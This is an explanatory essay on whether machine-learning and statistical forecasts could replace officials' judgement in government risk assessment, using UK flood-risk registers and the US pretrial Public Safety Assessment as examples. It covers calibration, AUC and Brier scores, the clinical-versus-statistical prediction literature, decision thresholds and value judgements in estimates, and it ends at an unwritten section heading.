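# Whether machine-learning forecasts can replace human judgement in government risk assessment

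## What governments estimate when they assess risk

Governments assess risk by estimating how likely a harmful event is and how much harm it would do, so that officials can decide beforehand what to do about it. Courts, child protection services and benefit agencies assess people and cases, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date, whether a child is in danger at home, or whether a claim is fraudulent. Civil protection, health and security departments assess hazards such as floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks. Officials in both fields already use statistics and computer models, but machine learning raises the possibility that a model could produce the estimates by itself, in place of the officials and experts who now make them.

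A risk estimate, strictly speaking, is a stated probability that a defined event will happen within a defined period. An example is "There is a 1–5% chance of a river flood of this severity at least once in the next five years", which people can later compare with what happened. "Flooding is a serious threat" is not a risk estimate, because it gives no probability or period.

Estimating an event's probability is only part of an assessment. Someone must also judge how bad the event would be, and someone must decide what to do about it. Arguments about machines in government often treat these tasks as one, though officials separate them, at least formally. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* puts probability and severity under "risk analysis" and the choice of remedies under a separate stage, "risk treatment". The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment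 (HSRA)* (2026) scores 22 health risks but gives no guidance on managing them, because that requires different experts and involves ethical, social, economic and political considerations.

### A hazard from start to finish: river flooding

The UK government's main assessment of hazards, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified. The government published a shorter version, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which the government published with it, gives a total of 95 risks: 87 that stand alone and 8 linked scenarios. Each risk has a lead department that owns it and must estimate its likelihood and impact, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

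An internal UK government method paper for an earlier round of the classified assessment, which the Covid-19 Inquiry later published, gives the clearest account of how a risk gets onto the list. A department that wants to add a risk writes a case for it and cites evidence, such as a recent emergency abroad or a change in what an attacker can do. A cross-government steering group then asks whether the scenario has consequences that no other entry covers, whether it is much more likely than entries with similar consequences, and where it would appear on the final chart. To qualify, a risk needs evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the coming year or, for an attack, credible evidence that somebody has the intent and the capability and that the country is vulnerable. Officials set aside, for later review, any risk that they have too little evidence to assess, so the least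 documented dangers can drop out before anyone has estimated them.

The list of risks changes with events and policy. In its 2026 guide, the UK government describes seven new entries, including a cyber attack on water infrastructure and serious disruption to the criminal justice system. Officials also removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies, on which Britain now depends much less (Defence Online, 2026).

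For each risk, the department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the Cabinet Office's *Fluvial flooding*, the 2023 edition's entry on rivers, the flood strikes a large urban area at night after two weeks of rain. Water overtops the defences and may breach them. People die, many others need help to evacuate, and homes and businesses lose electricity and telecoms for days or weeks. Officials also describe a milder variation with fewer breaches and a harsher one in which surface water adds to the flood on already saturated ground.

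The percentage that follows is the probability of this scenario, not of a river flooding somewhere in Britain, which happens most winters. If the department had described a slightly milder flood, it would have arrived at a higher probability and a lower impact score from the same rivers and data. Whoever writes the scenario therefore determines part of the estimate, and a model cannot produce a probability until a person or another program has written the scenario.

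Departments estimate the chance that the scenario will occur at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. They then convert the percentage into a score. In the 2026 edition, a score of 1 means below 0.2%, 2 means 0.2–1%, 3 means 1–5%, 4 means 5–25% and 5 means above 25%. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) uses the same bands and explains that the top band starts so low because every risk on the list is fairly unlikely.

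A flood assessed over five years and a cyber attack assessed over two can share a square on the chart even though the attack is more than twice as likely in any given year. A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year, while a 5% chance over two years is about 2.5%.

How departments estimate the percentage depends on the risk. For floods and accidents, they draw on data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, analysts consider the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. They express the result on a yardstick from the intelligence profession, on which "highly unlikely" means 5–25% and "realistic probability" means 40–50%.

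Officials score the scenario's impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment. In the 2025 edition, an impact score of 4 corresponds to 201–1,000 deaths or to costs in the billions of pounds. Officials must also choose how to combine the seven scores into one. The UK government says in its 2026 guide that the most severe consequences drive the overall score, whereas the UK Health Security Agency averages its scores. A hazard that is severe on one dimension and mild on the rest would score high under the first method and middling under the second. River flooding scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact in both the 2025 and 2026 editions.

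Panels of experts from government, industry, charities and universities then challenge the figures, each under an independent chair. The earlier method paper names ten such groups, including a Natural Hazards Partnership and one for behavioural science. According to the 2025 edition, the panels correct and add information, point out uncertainty, resolve inconsistent impact scores, improve how departments communicate impact and identify long-term trends. None of these tasks involves comparing earlier percentages with what later happened. That comparison would show little for a single entry, since it is no surprise when a 3% event does not occur in five years, but it would begin to be informative across 95 entries and several editions.

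Officials rate their confidence in each score, and the register shows the uncertainty as lines around a dot on the chart. Some of these ranges are wide. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 range for a digital outage runs from moderate to catastrophic impact, and from a 1% likelihood to more than 25%, which covers three of the five likelihood bands.

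British officials also disagree about which threats the method suits. In the 2026 guide they give future pandemics a likelihood of 5–25% and a catastrophic impact, and they include "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen. A month earlier the UK Health Security Agency, using a similar method, had declined to score disease X because it did not think the method appropriate for an entirely hypothetical threat. Both positions may be defensible, because officials can use the record of past pandemics to estimate the chance of another, but they have no such record for a pathogen nobody has seen.

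Officials can use a five-year score to plan, but they need other estimates of the same hazard to decide which streets to evacuate on a given day. Models already produce many of these estimates. The UK government's *Risk of Flooding from Rivers and Sea* maps sort places by their yearly chance of flooding, from "high" (at least 3.3%, or 1 in 30) to "very low" (under 0.1%). Its *Estimating potential economic costs of flooding* explains that the Environment Agency's national flood assessment relies on simulated floods because most places have no record of the rarest and worst ones. The Flood Forecasting Centre (2026) issues guidance for the next five days on a chart of likelihood against impact. The Environment Agency and local responders then warn residents, put up temporary barriers and evacuate people.

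### A person from start to finish: a pretrial score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person awaits trial at home or in jail. Courts in several states give the judge a score from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which draws on nine facts about the person's age, current charge and criminal record. It does not use race, ethnicity or geography, according to *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), a guide from the tool's developer, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. Researchers found that adding facts from interviews with defendants did not improve the predictions (Stanford Law School, 2019).

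The score covers three events: the person misses a hearing and the court issues a warrant or something similar, police arrest the person again, and police arrest the person for a violent offence. The Utah State Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) states explicitly that the period runs until the case ends. Arrest here is a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for the one courts care about, which is a new crime.

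The score for missed court hearings can be calculated by hand. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the scoring guide for the tool, assigns one point for a pending charge and one for any earlier conviction. One missed hearing in the past two years adds two points, two or more add four, and a missed hearing further back adds one. A man with a pending charge, an old conviction for theft and one missed hearing last year has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which a conversion table turns into a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. If he had missed two hearings last year, he would have 6 points and a scaled score of 5.

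Court staff look up the nine facts, and software calculates the score. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand, to avoid human error.

To turn a risk score into a probability, somebody has to count how people with that score went on to behave. An explanatory sheet from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which Fresno County in California hosts, shows a success rate of 89% for a missed-hearing score of 1 and 85% for a new-arrest score of 2, which means estimated risks of 11% and 15%. These rates need checking locally. The Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) did this for arrests in the county between January 2016 and January 2020. Each step up the new-arrest scale went with a similar rise in arrests, apart from small departures in the middle. For missed hearings, the researchers found weak evidence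 that the steps were uneven.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Promoting Success* explains that the PSA does not recommend whether to release or detain a defendant. Policymakers and community members in each place write a Release Conditions Matrix, which pairs scores with conditions. In the Fresno example, low scores lead to release on the defendant's own promise to return, and a 5 for missed hearings with a 6 for new arrests leads to release with pretrial services. The judge can depart from the matrix. This is an override, an official's decision to go against the recommendation based on an estimate.

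### The steps a machine could take over

Both examples follow the same five steps, and a machine could in principle take over any of them without taking over the rest. Full automation means that a model's output takes effect without a person reviewing the individual case or hazard. Human oversight means that a person can review, change or stop the estimate or the resulting action.

| Step | River flooding | Pretrial release | What full automation would mean |
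|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the risk | A department proposes it and a steering group accepts or rejects it | The developers chose three events to predict | A program chooses what to assess, and nobody reviews the choice |
| Estimating likelihood | A department sets a percentage and experts challenge it | Software adds up the points | The model's probability stands, though no person has looked at this hazard or this defendant |
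| Estimating impact | Officials score seven dimensions of harm | The tool offers only a separate flag for violence | A model forecasts deaths, costs and disruption and weighs them against each other |
| Setting the threshold for action | Officials decide which squares of the chart call for specific plans | A local group writes the matrix | A program picks the probability at which action starts |
| Acting | Agencies warn, build barriers and evacuate | The judge releases or detains | The warning goes out, or the defendant stays in jail, on the model's output alone |

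The PSA shows that one step can be fully automated while the whole arrangement stays under human control. Software does the scoring and staff may not do it by hand, but a judge sees the result before it affects anyone. If the judge were removed and the software left unchanged, the arrangement would become fully automated, but a study of the software's accuracy would show no difference.

Setting the threshold differs from the other steps. Someone must decide whether a 20% chance of a new arrest counts as high risk or whether the chance must reach 45%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of risk tools in criminal courts, call this a normative question rather than an empirical one. A lower threshold identifies more of the people who would be arrested again, but also restricts more of those who would not. A program can find the best cut-off only after someone has specified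 how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

### Rules, scores, models and forecasters

People use "algorithm" for very different things, including rules, which attach a fixed consequence to a condition without estimating anything. A court that released everyone charged with a minor offence would be following a rule, and so would a court that applied its release matrix line by line.

An actuarial score adds up a few recorded facts using fixed weights. Researchers decide in advance which facts count and how to combine them. The PSA is one such score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard technique for relating facts to a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers for ease of use.

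A machine-learning model learns from past cases how to combine the facts into a prediction. Training tries many versions of the formula and keeps the one with the smallest prediction error. The model can therefore pick up patterns that a simple sum misses, such as a missed hearing mattering more at 19 than at 50, if the data show that. Courts mostly do not use such models, although public debate tends to assume they do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board, which averages the output of many decision trees. They also describe the evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods as mixed, and suggest that this is because the models have so few inputs. Age, charges and criminal record contain little hidden structure to find, and machine learning gains most from rich material such as images, sound and text.

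An AI forecaster is a newer kind of system that uses a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) to research a question about the future and return a probability. It does not need a table of past cases of the event. An official could give it a department's written description of a worst-case scenario and get a percentage back, which is not possible with the PSA or a parole model.

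### Telling a good estimate from a bad one

The same few measures apply to probabilities from any source. Suppose an agency watches 100 areas for a year and 10 of them flood. The base rate, which is how often the event happens across the whole group, is 10%.

Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct, is a poor measure of a flood forecast. If 10 areas out of 100 flood, a forecaster who predicts "no flood" everywhere is right about the other 90 but misses every flood.

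Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster, Anna, gives every area a 10% chance of flooding, and exactly 10% of the areas flood. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help the agency decide where to put its sandbags, because she gave every area the same probability.

Her colleague Bashir gives 40% to 20 areas, of which 8 flood, and 2.5% to the other 80, of which 2 flood. Since 8 is 40% of 20 and 2 is 2.5% of 80, he is perfectly calibrated too. He has also separated the more dangerous areas from the safer ones. This ability to rank cases is called discrimination. It is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a random area that flooded had a higher forecast than a random area that stayed dry, with ties counting as half. The 10 flooded areas and 90 dry areas form 900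 pairs. Bashir ranks the flooded area higher in 624 of them and ties in 252, so his AUC is (624 + 126) / 900, or about 0.83. Anna ties in every pair, so her AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

The Brier score takes in calibration and discrimination at once. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for a flood and 0 for none, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

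For Anna, each flooded area contributes (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and each dry one 0.1² = 0.01. These add up to 8.1 + 0.9 = 9, which divided by 100 areas gives a score of 0.09. Bashir's 20 high-risk areas contribute 4.8 and his 80 low-risk areas 1.95, which gives him a score of 0.0675. Both are calibrated, so Bashir's better score comes entirely from discrimination.

Clare, a third forecaster, ranks the areas as Bashir does but doubles all his numbers, to 80% and 5%. Her AUC is still 0.83, but her Brier score is 0.10, which is worse than Anna's, even though Anna gave every area the same probability. Clare's forecasts are as useful as Bashir's if the agency has sandbags for exactly 20 areas, because it needs only the ranking. But if it has to decide whether to evacuate a town, the difference between 40% and 80% may change its decision.

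The Brier score is hard to interpret for rare events. A forecaster who always predicts the base rate scores 0.09 when floods hit 10% of areas and about 0.01 when they hit 1%. A very low score may therefore reflect only how rare the event is, so the fair comparison is with the score from always predicting the base rate.

Research on courts has mostly tested how well tools rank defendants by risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73, which are clearly better than guessing but below Bashir's 0.83. Very few validation studies of such tools report calibration. When a judge reads that a defendant has a 15% chance of a new arrest, the evidence for that figure is therefore usually weaker than the evidence that the defendant is riskier than someone with a lower score.

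## The case for letting models make the estimates

A risk score with known faults may still be better than the official it would replace. People who want models to make the estimates therefore compare the two on the same cases. Psychologists and sociologists have made such comparisons since the 1920s, and formulas have rarely been less accurate than people.

### What Meehl and Grove found

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He took 21 facts about each, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, and counted those that experts considered good or bad signs. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than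 Burgess's count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, whereas the count gave a prediction for everyone.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 studies of this kind in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Clinical prediction, in his sense, is what most officials do when they read the file, perhaps discuss it with colleagues, and reach a conclusion. Statistical prediction combines the facts by a fixed procedure, such as an equation or a table, that always gives the same answer for the same facts. The two methods differ in how they combine facts, not in what kind of facts they can use. A formula can include a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn" as easily as the patient's age.

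The clinicians did not do better in any of these studies. Meehl originally counted one in their favour, but its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie.

William Grove, also at Minnesota, later led a much larger review. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average. In Grove and Meehl's earlier summary of the review, which covers 136 studies, the formula was clearly ahead in 64, the two methods were about level in 64, and people were ahead in 8, or about 6%. A method counted as clearly ahead if its lead was at least as large as the gap between 60% and 50% correct predictions. The 2000 paper puts the formula's share of clear wins at 33–47%, depending on the analysis, so 64 out of 136 is at the top of that range.

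Experts did at least as well as the formula in more than half of the studies. Grove and Meehl count the ties in favour of the formula, partly because it is usually cheaper. They also note that in most of the studies the experts had all the formula's information and more, while the formula never had more than the experts. The eight studies in which experts did better had no subject or profession in common. More experienced experts did little better than beginners, so an agency whose experts are less accurate than a formula can't expect to close the gap by hiring more senior staff.

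The 136 studies cover health and human behaviour, including parole violations and violence. They are relevant to courts and child protection but provide no direct evidence about floods or earthquakes.

### Why a formula beats the expert it copies

A formula can predict better than an expert even when it is built only from the expert's own judgements, so its advantage doesn't depend on using data from more outcomes than any one person has seen. In a typical experiment, researchers ask an expert to rate a set of files, work out which weights on the facts best reproduce her ratings, and then use those weights to make the predictions in her place. Dawes (1979) reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that such copies consistently predict better than the people they copy. In one study, 29 clinical psychologists used a personality test to judge whether patients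 would turn out to be psychotic or neurotic, and the copies were more accurate than 26 of them.

The usual explanation is consistency. An expert's rating of a file depends on how much weight she usually gives each fact, but also on whatever else happens to influence her that day. A model that copies her judgement applies her usual weights in the same way every time.

Suppose a judge, Dora, estimates the chance that defendants will miss their next hearing. She starts at 10% and adds, on average, 10 percentage points for every hearing they have missed before. Suppose this policy is exactly right, so that 20% of defendants with one missed hearing miss the next one, and 30% of those with two. But Dora is inconsistent. On half of her days she adds nothing for a missed hearing, and on the other half she adds 20 points. (A real judge would probably vary less, but this keeps the numbers simple.)

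Take 100 defendants who have each missed two hearings, 30 of whom will miss the next. The formula copied from Dora's average gives them all 30%. Dora gives 10% to those she sees on her lenient days and 50% to those she sees on her strict days. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

- Formula: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21
- Dora on lenient days: 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25
- Dora on strict days: 0.3 × 0.5² + 0.7 × 0.5² = 0.25

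Dora's policy is perfect, but she scores no better than someone who says 50% every time. Her 20-point swing adds 0.04, the square of 0.2, to her Brier score. In general, random variation around the right probability raises the expected Brier score by the average square of the variation.

Dora's inconsistency also makes her rank defendants less accurately. Suppose she assesses one defendant with a single missed hearing and another with two, each on a random day. The formula always correctly ranks the second defendant as riskier, but Dora does so only half of the time. A quarter of the time she gives both 10%, and a quarter of the time she gives 30% to the safer defendant and 10% to the riskier one.

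This example assumes that Dora's swings have nothing to do with the defendants. If she says 50% because she has noticed something real, the copy loses that information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the machine's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded facts. They write the judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant facts missing from the record, such as a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as the effect of tiredness. A formula that uses only X removes the noise but also leaves out the unrecorded facts.

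The copying experiments mostly measure how much ε reduces accuracy. The psychologists in the study above, for example, saw only the test scores that the formula used, so they had no U to add. Grove's review is better evidence on U, because its experts usually had extra information. They still seldom beat the formulas.

Dawes then tested how much the experts' weights mattered. He and a colleague, Corrigan, kept only the direction in which each fact pointed (higher test scores go with higher grades, for example) and used a computer to pick the size of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each study. They also tried giving every fact the same weight. The figures in the table are correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last column uses weights fitted to actual outcomes and then tested on new cases.

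| What people predicted | People | Copies of those people | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, as judged by other Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, as judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| How Oregon teachers later rated their graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

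Formulas with random weights outperformed the people in every row. The last row is the least certain because the admissions committee's figure is based on only 23 students, but the other three rows show the same pattern. Once a formula includes the right facts and counts each in the right direction, the exact weights make little difference. If X and Y are two unrelated facts measured on the same scale, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80.

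Equal weights even beat fitted weights in three of the four rows. Fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the data, and Dawes estimates that they may need 15 or 20 past cases for every fact in the formula before they do better than equal weights. Across Grove and Meehl's 136 studies, however, weighted formulas did best, and plain sums of raw scores did less well. Dawes would not have expected raw sums to do well, since he insists on putting all the facts on a common scale first.

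An equal-weights score is attractive to a government with few past cases to learn from, but it only ranks people, without giving a probability. Dawes thinks a ranking is enough for most social choices, because they involve picking the best of several options, as when a university fills a fixed number of places. A ranking would also suit a benefit agency with time to investigate 50 claims, but not a judge who has to decide whether one defendant's risk is too high.

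Dawes thinks experts still have an important job, because people are good at knowing what to look for, though bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did.

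### Different officials, the same file

Officials can be inconsistent with themselves, as Dora was, and they can also disagree with one another. Researchers call both kinds of random variation noise. Dawes describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers looked at the same five financial ratios for 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were correct for 80%. Nine officers did better than this, three did equally well and 31 did worse. Officers with different scores must have disagreed about at least some firms, even though they had all seen the same figures.

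This was also the only published study Dawes knew of in which copying the experts had seemed to fail, since the copies were right about only 72% of the firms. But the ratios were badly skewed. When another psychologist, Lewis Goldberg, rescaled them, 72% of the copies beat the officers they were based on.

Inconsistent risk estimates are unfair as well as inaccurate. If two caseworkers would give the same family different estimates, whether the family faces an investigation depends partly on which of them handles the case. Using the same formula for every case removes that element of chance, although any mistake in the formula affects every family it applies to.

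Dawes also considers formulas ethically better, but for a different reason. He knows of no evidence that people predict better than formulas, so in his view an institution that relies on human judgement is cheating the people it serves. He tells of a young woman who thought it horribly unfair that a psychology department had rejected her on the basis of numbers, without an interview. He replies that the department could not have learned what she was like from an interview either, and that her grades summed up three and a half years of her work. He is also wary of exceptions, because a university that admits somebody with a low score for a special talent turns away somebody with a higher score who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

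Formulas also show how little anyone can predict. A dean once told Dawes that a correlation of 0.4 for the formula against 0.2 for the admissions committee meant little, because both were so low. Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variation in students' later success was better than explaining 4%. He suspected the dean was assuming that somebody could predict the remaining 84%. Dawes thought much of it was due to luck that nobody could see in an application.

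### Cost, coverage and testing

Meehl conservatively estimated that making decisions about a patient in a case conference at a US veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under a psychologist's supervision. Formulas don't always save money, though. Grove and Meehl also mention a commercial service that charged about $30 to interpret a personality test. A clinician paid $30 an hour typically took 10 to 40 minutes to do the same work, which cost $5 to $20.

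A formula can also cover more cases. A benefit agency could score every claim on the day it arrives, even if its staff can examine only a small fraction of them.

Outsiders can also check a published formula. A defence lawyer with the scoring guide for the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that uses nine facts, can redo the calculation and find a mistake. Nobody can check a judge's unwritten reasoning this way. The advantage is limited to simple, published scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the company behind COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used by American courts, provides little documentation of how it works, so researchers have had to reconstruct its method. They add that machine-learning models are harder to inspect than the older scores.

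An agency can test a formula before it affects anyone, which is perhaps the most useful practical advantage. It can run the formula on last year's closed cases, compare the predictions with what happened, change the weights and try again. These tests are limited because the records show only what happened after the decisions officials made. They can't show whether a defendant who waited in jail would have come to court if released.

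Agencies sometimes object that a formula from elsewhere may not suit their own population. Grove and Meehl reply that the staff also trained elsewhere, often under teachers who disagreed with one another, and that nobody has tested the staff's judgement at all. A worried agency can have a clerk tally the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred cases.

### The broken leg

A common objection is that statistics describe groups, whereas an official has to deal with one particular person. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine a physician who recommends a risky operation to a patient, who then asks how many people die of it. Nobody would accept the reply that the patient is unique and shouldn't be asking about statistics.

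They do admit a real difficulty: a person belongs to many groups at once. To estimate the chance that Meehl, then 75, would die within a year, an insurer could start with the death rate for white men of that age, raise it because he had a damaged heart valve, and lower it because he walked five miles a day. Each figure is correct for the group it describes. But an insurer can't keep adding facts for ever, because ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, many of them too small to give a reliable rate.

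Some facts will always be missing from a formula, and occasionally one of them is decisive. In Meehl's 1954 example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. If the researcher then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, the researcher should ignore the formula.

Meehl accepted this exception but thought people claimed it far too often. A hip cast is safe to rely on because anyone can see it and everyone knows how it limits a person's movements. By contrast, a parole officer who overrules a formula because a prisoner seems remorseful may be wrong both about the remorse and about whether remorse prevents crime. People also tend to remember the times they corrected the formula's mistakes and forget the times they introduced their own.

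Grove and Meehl use arithmetic to argue that when an official and a formula disagree, the official is usually right no more than half the time. Suppose each makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and they agree on 80. In each of the other 20 cases, exactly one of them is right. If the official were right in 12 of those 20, he would beat the formula by four cases overall. But the comparative studies show that officials seldom beat formulas, so a result like this must be rare.

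Grove and Meehl acknowledge a gap in the argument, which is that not every disagreement involves a supposed broken leg. Many arise because the official weighs the ordinary facts inconsistently. Suppose four of the 20 disagreements involve real broken legs and the official is right about all of them, but he is right in only five of the other 16. He gets nine of the 20 right and the formula gets 11, so an agency that forbade all overrides would gain two cases. If it allowed overrides only for real broken legs, it would get 15 right. Grove and Meehl therefore recommend that officials learn to overrule the formula only for very clear reasons. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether such overrides improve accuracy. Researchers have since examined overrides by judges and caseworkers, but the studies in Grove's review could not settle the question because they compared total scores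 without separating the kinds of disagreement.

### Automating only the estimate

A narrower version of the case is that models should make the estimates while elected officials set the goals. Dawes describes an early example of this division, though it did not involve a predictive model. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch from their standard ammunition to hollow-point bullets, which they thought would more reliably stop a person from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the new bullets would cause worse injuries. Each side found ballistics experts to support it and argued about particular bullets.

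Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, separated the questions. They first asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and got three aims: stopping a person who might shoot back, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on each aim, without saying which aim mattered most. The policymakers could not agree on that either, so the researchers suggested counting all three equally. The city council accepted the bullet with the highest overall score, which was better at stopping people than the standard one and less likely to cause injury than either the standard one or the one the police had asked for.

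The Denver case shows that officials can settle their aims separately from the facts, but human experts supplied the facts in that case. A model could take over the experts' part only where it had suitable data. The equal weights were also a value judgement. The researchers proposed them, and they became legitimate only when the council accepted the result.

Pretrial courts already divide the work in a similar way when software calculates the score and a local group decides what should follow from it. The judge may also have aims that a risk estimate does not address, such as deterrence and retribution, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say can affect a decision whatever the predicted risk. Two judges could therefore accept the same estimate of a 15% chance of a new arrest and reach different decisions without either being wrong about the facts.

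Keeping policy goals out of the estimate itself is harder, because someone has to choose which event the model will predict, such as any new arrest or only a violent one. If elected officials leave that choice to the model's developers, they let the developers set some of the goals too.

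## The case for keeping human judgement

Supporters of human judgement can accept that formulas usually predict at least as well as experts. They can still argue that someone must decide what to do about a predicted probability, that models often learn to predict the wrong event, and that nobody can predict some outcomes well enough to act on them. They can also argue that officials do things no formula does, such as noticing that the question has changed and answering to the person affected.

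### A probability does not decide anything

Suppose an agency has to decide tonight whether to evacuate a riverside village. Call the probability of a flood p. A false alarm costs F: people lose a night's sleep and perhaps a day's work. A miss costs M, which is how much worse off the village is if the flood comes and everyone has stayed than if everyone had left. If the agency evacuates, its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If it waits, its expected loss is p × M. Evacuating is therefore better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

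p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, an agency should evacuate when the chance of a flood is above 1/20, or 5%. If a miss is only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/5, or 20%. Two agencies with the same 10% forecast could therefore both be right if one evacuated and the other waited. A flood model cannot determine how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because that depends on how people value lives, homes and disruption.

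M also depends on whether the action works. Suppose evacuating a village does 1 unit of harm, and a flood would do 20 units if everyone stayed. If evacuating prevents all of the flood's harm, M is 20 − 1 = 19 and the threshold is 5%. But if the only road out is likely to flood first, evacuating may prevent only a quarter of that harm, or 5 units. M is then 5 − 1 = 4 and the threshold is 20%. Even with a better forecast of the river's height, the agency would still have to estimate how many people would get out.

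*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes the same gap between predicting and acting in decisions about people. If a student whom a model rates as likely to drop out is planning to move to another city, help with schoolwork will achieve little. A judge who sets a high bail because a defendant seems risky can make reoffending more likely. Wang and colleagues are partly answering Kleinberg and colleagues, who argued that in many policy problems a prediction is all a government needs. Kleinberg's example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues say they have not come across a real policy problem that simple. Flood warnings are close, since an evacuation doesn't change the river, but the agency still needs to know what evacuating would achieve.

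A government can still automate p. Officials can set F and M in public and let the model's probability trigger the action, much as Denver's council set its aims and left the ballistics to experts. This may improve on case-by-case decisions, in which officials also use a threshold but don't state it. A judge who detains people with a 10% risk of a new arrest treats releasing someone who is then rearrested as at least nine times as bad as detaining someone needlessly. Few judges would describe their decisions that way, and another judge in the same court may use a ratio of four.

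Wang and colleagues note, however, that for most uses there is no consensus on how to weigh false alarms against misses. In a pretrial case, a false alarm harms the defendant, while a miss harms a future victim. The harm from a false alarm, F, also varies between defendants, because a week in jail does more damage to a single parent with a job than to someone with neither. A fixed threshold suits decisions in which the harms are much the same every time. Where they vary, somebody has to adjust the threshold to the case, though that person can still take p from a model.

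### Value judgements inside the estimate

This division of labour assumes that p itself is free of value judgements. The philosopher Richard Rudner denied that in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, it should take much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

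Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do, which is what automating p would involve. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that somebody who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and must have decided that the evidence for that figure was good enough.

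Heather Douglas took the argument further in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and Douglas argued that scientists face it well before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does.

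Model developers make similar choices. A child protection agency might have records on 1,000 families, with confirmed maltreatment in 30 and unconfirmed reports about another 50. The base rate is 3% if the developers count only confirmed cases and 8% if they count every report. If the agency investigates above a threshold of 5%, it would investigate the average family only under the second definition. Officials could debate F and M carefully and still miss the effect of how the event was defined.

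Still, a caseworker who estimates risk without a model also has to decide what counts as maltreatment, and she may decide differently from one case to the next. With a model, the agency can write down alternative definitions, run the model with each and see which families would be treated differently. Douglas's argument therefore gives officials a good reason to control how developers build a model, but a weaker reason to make the estimates themselves.

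### Predicting the wrong event

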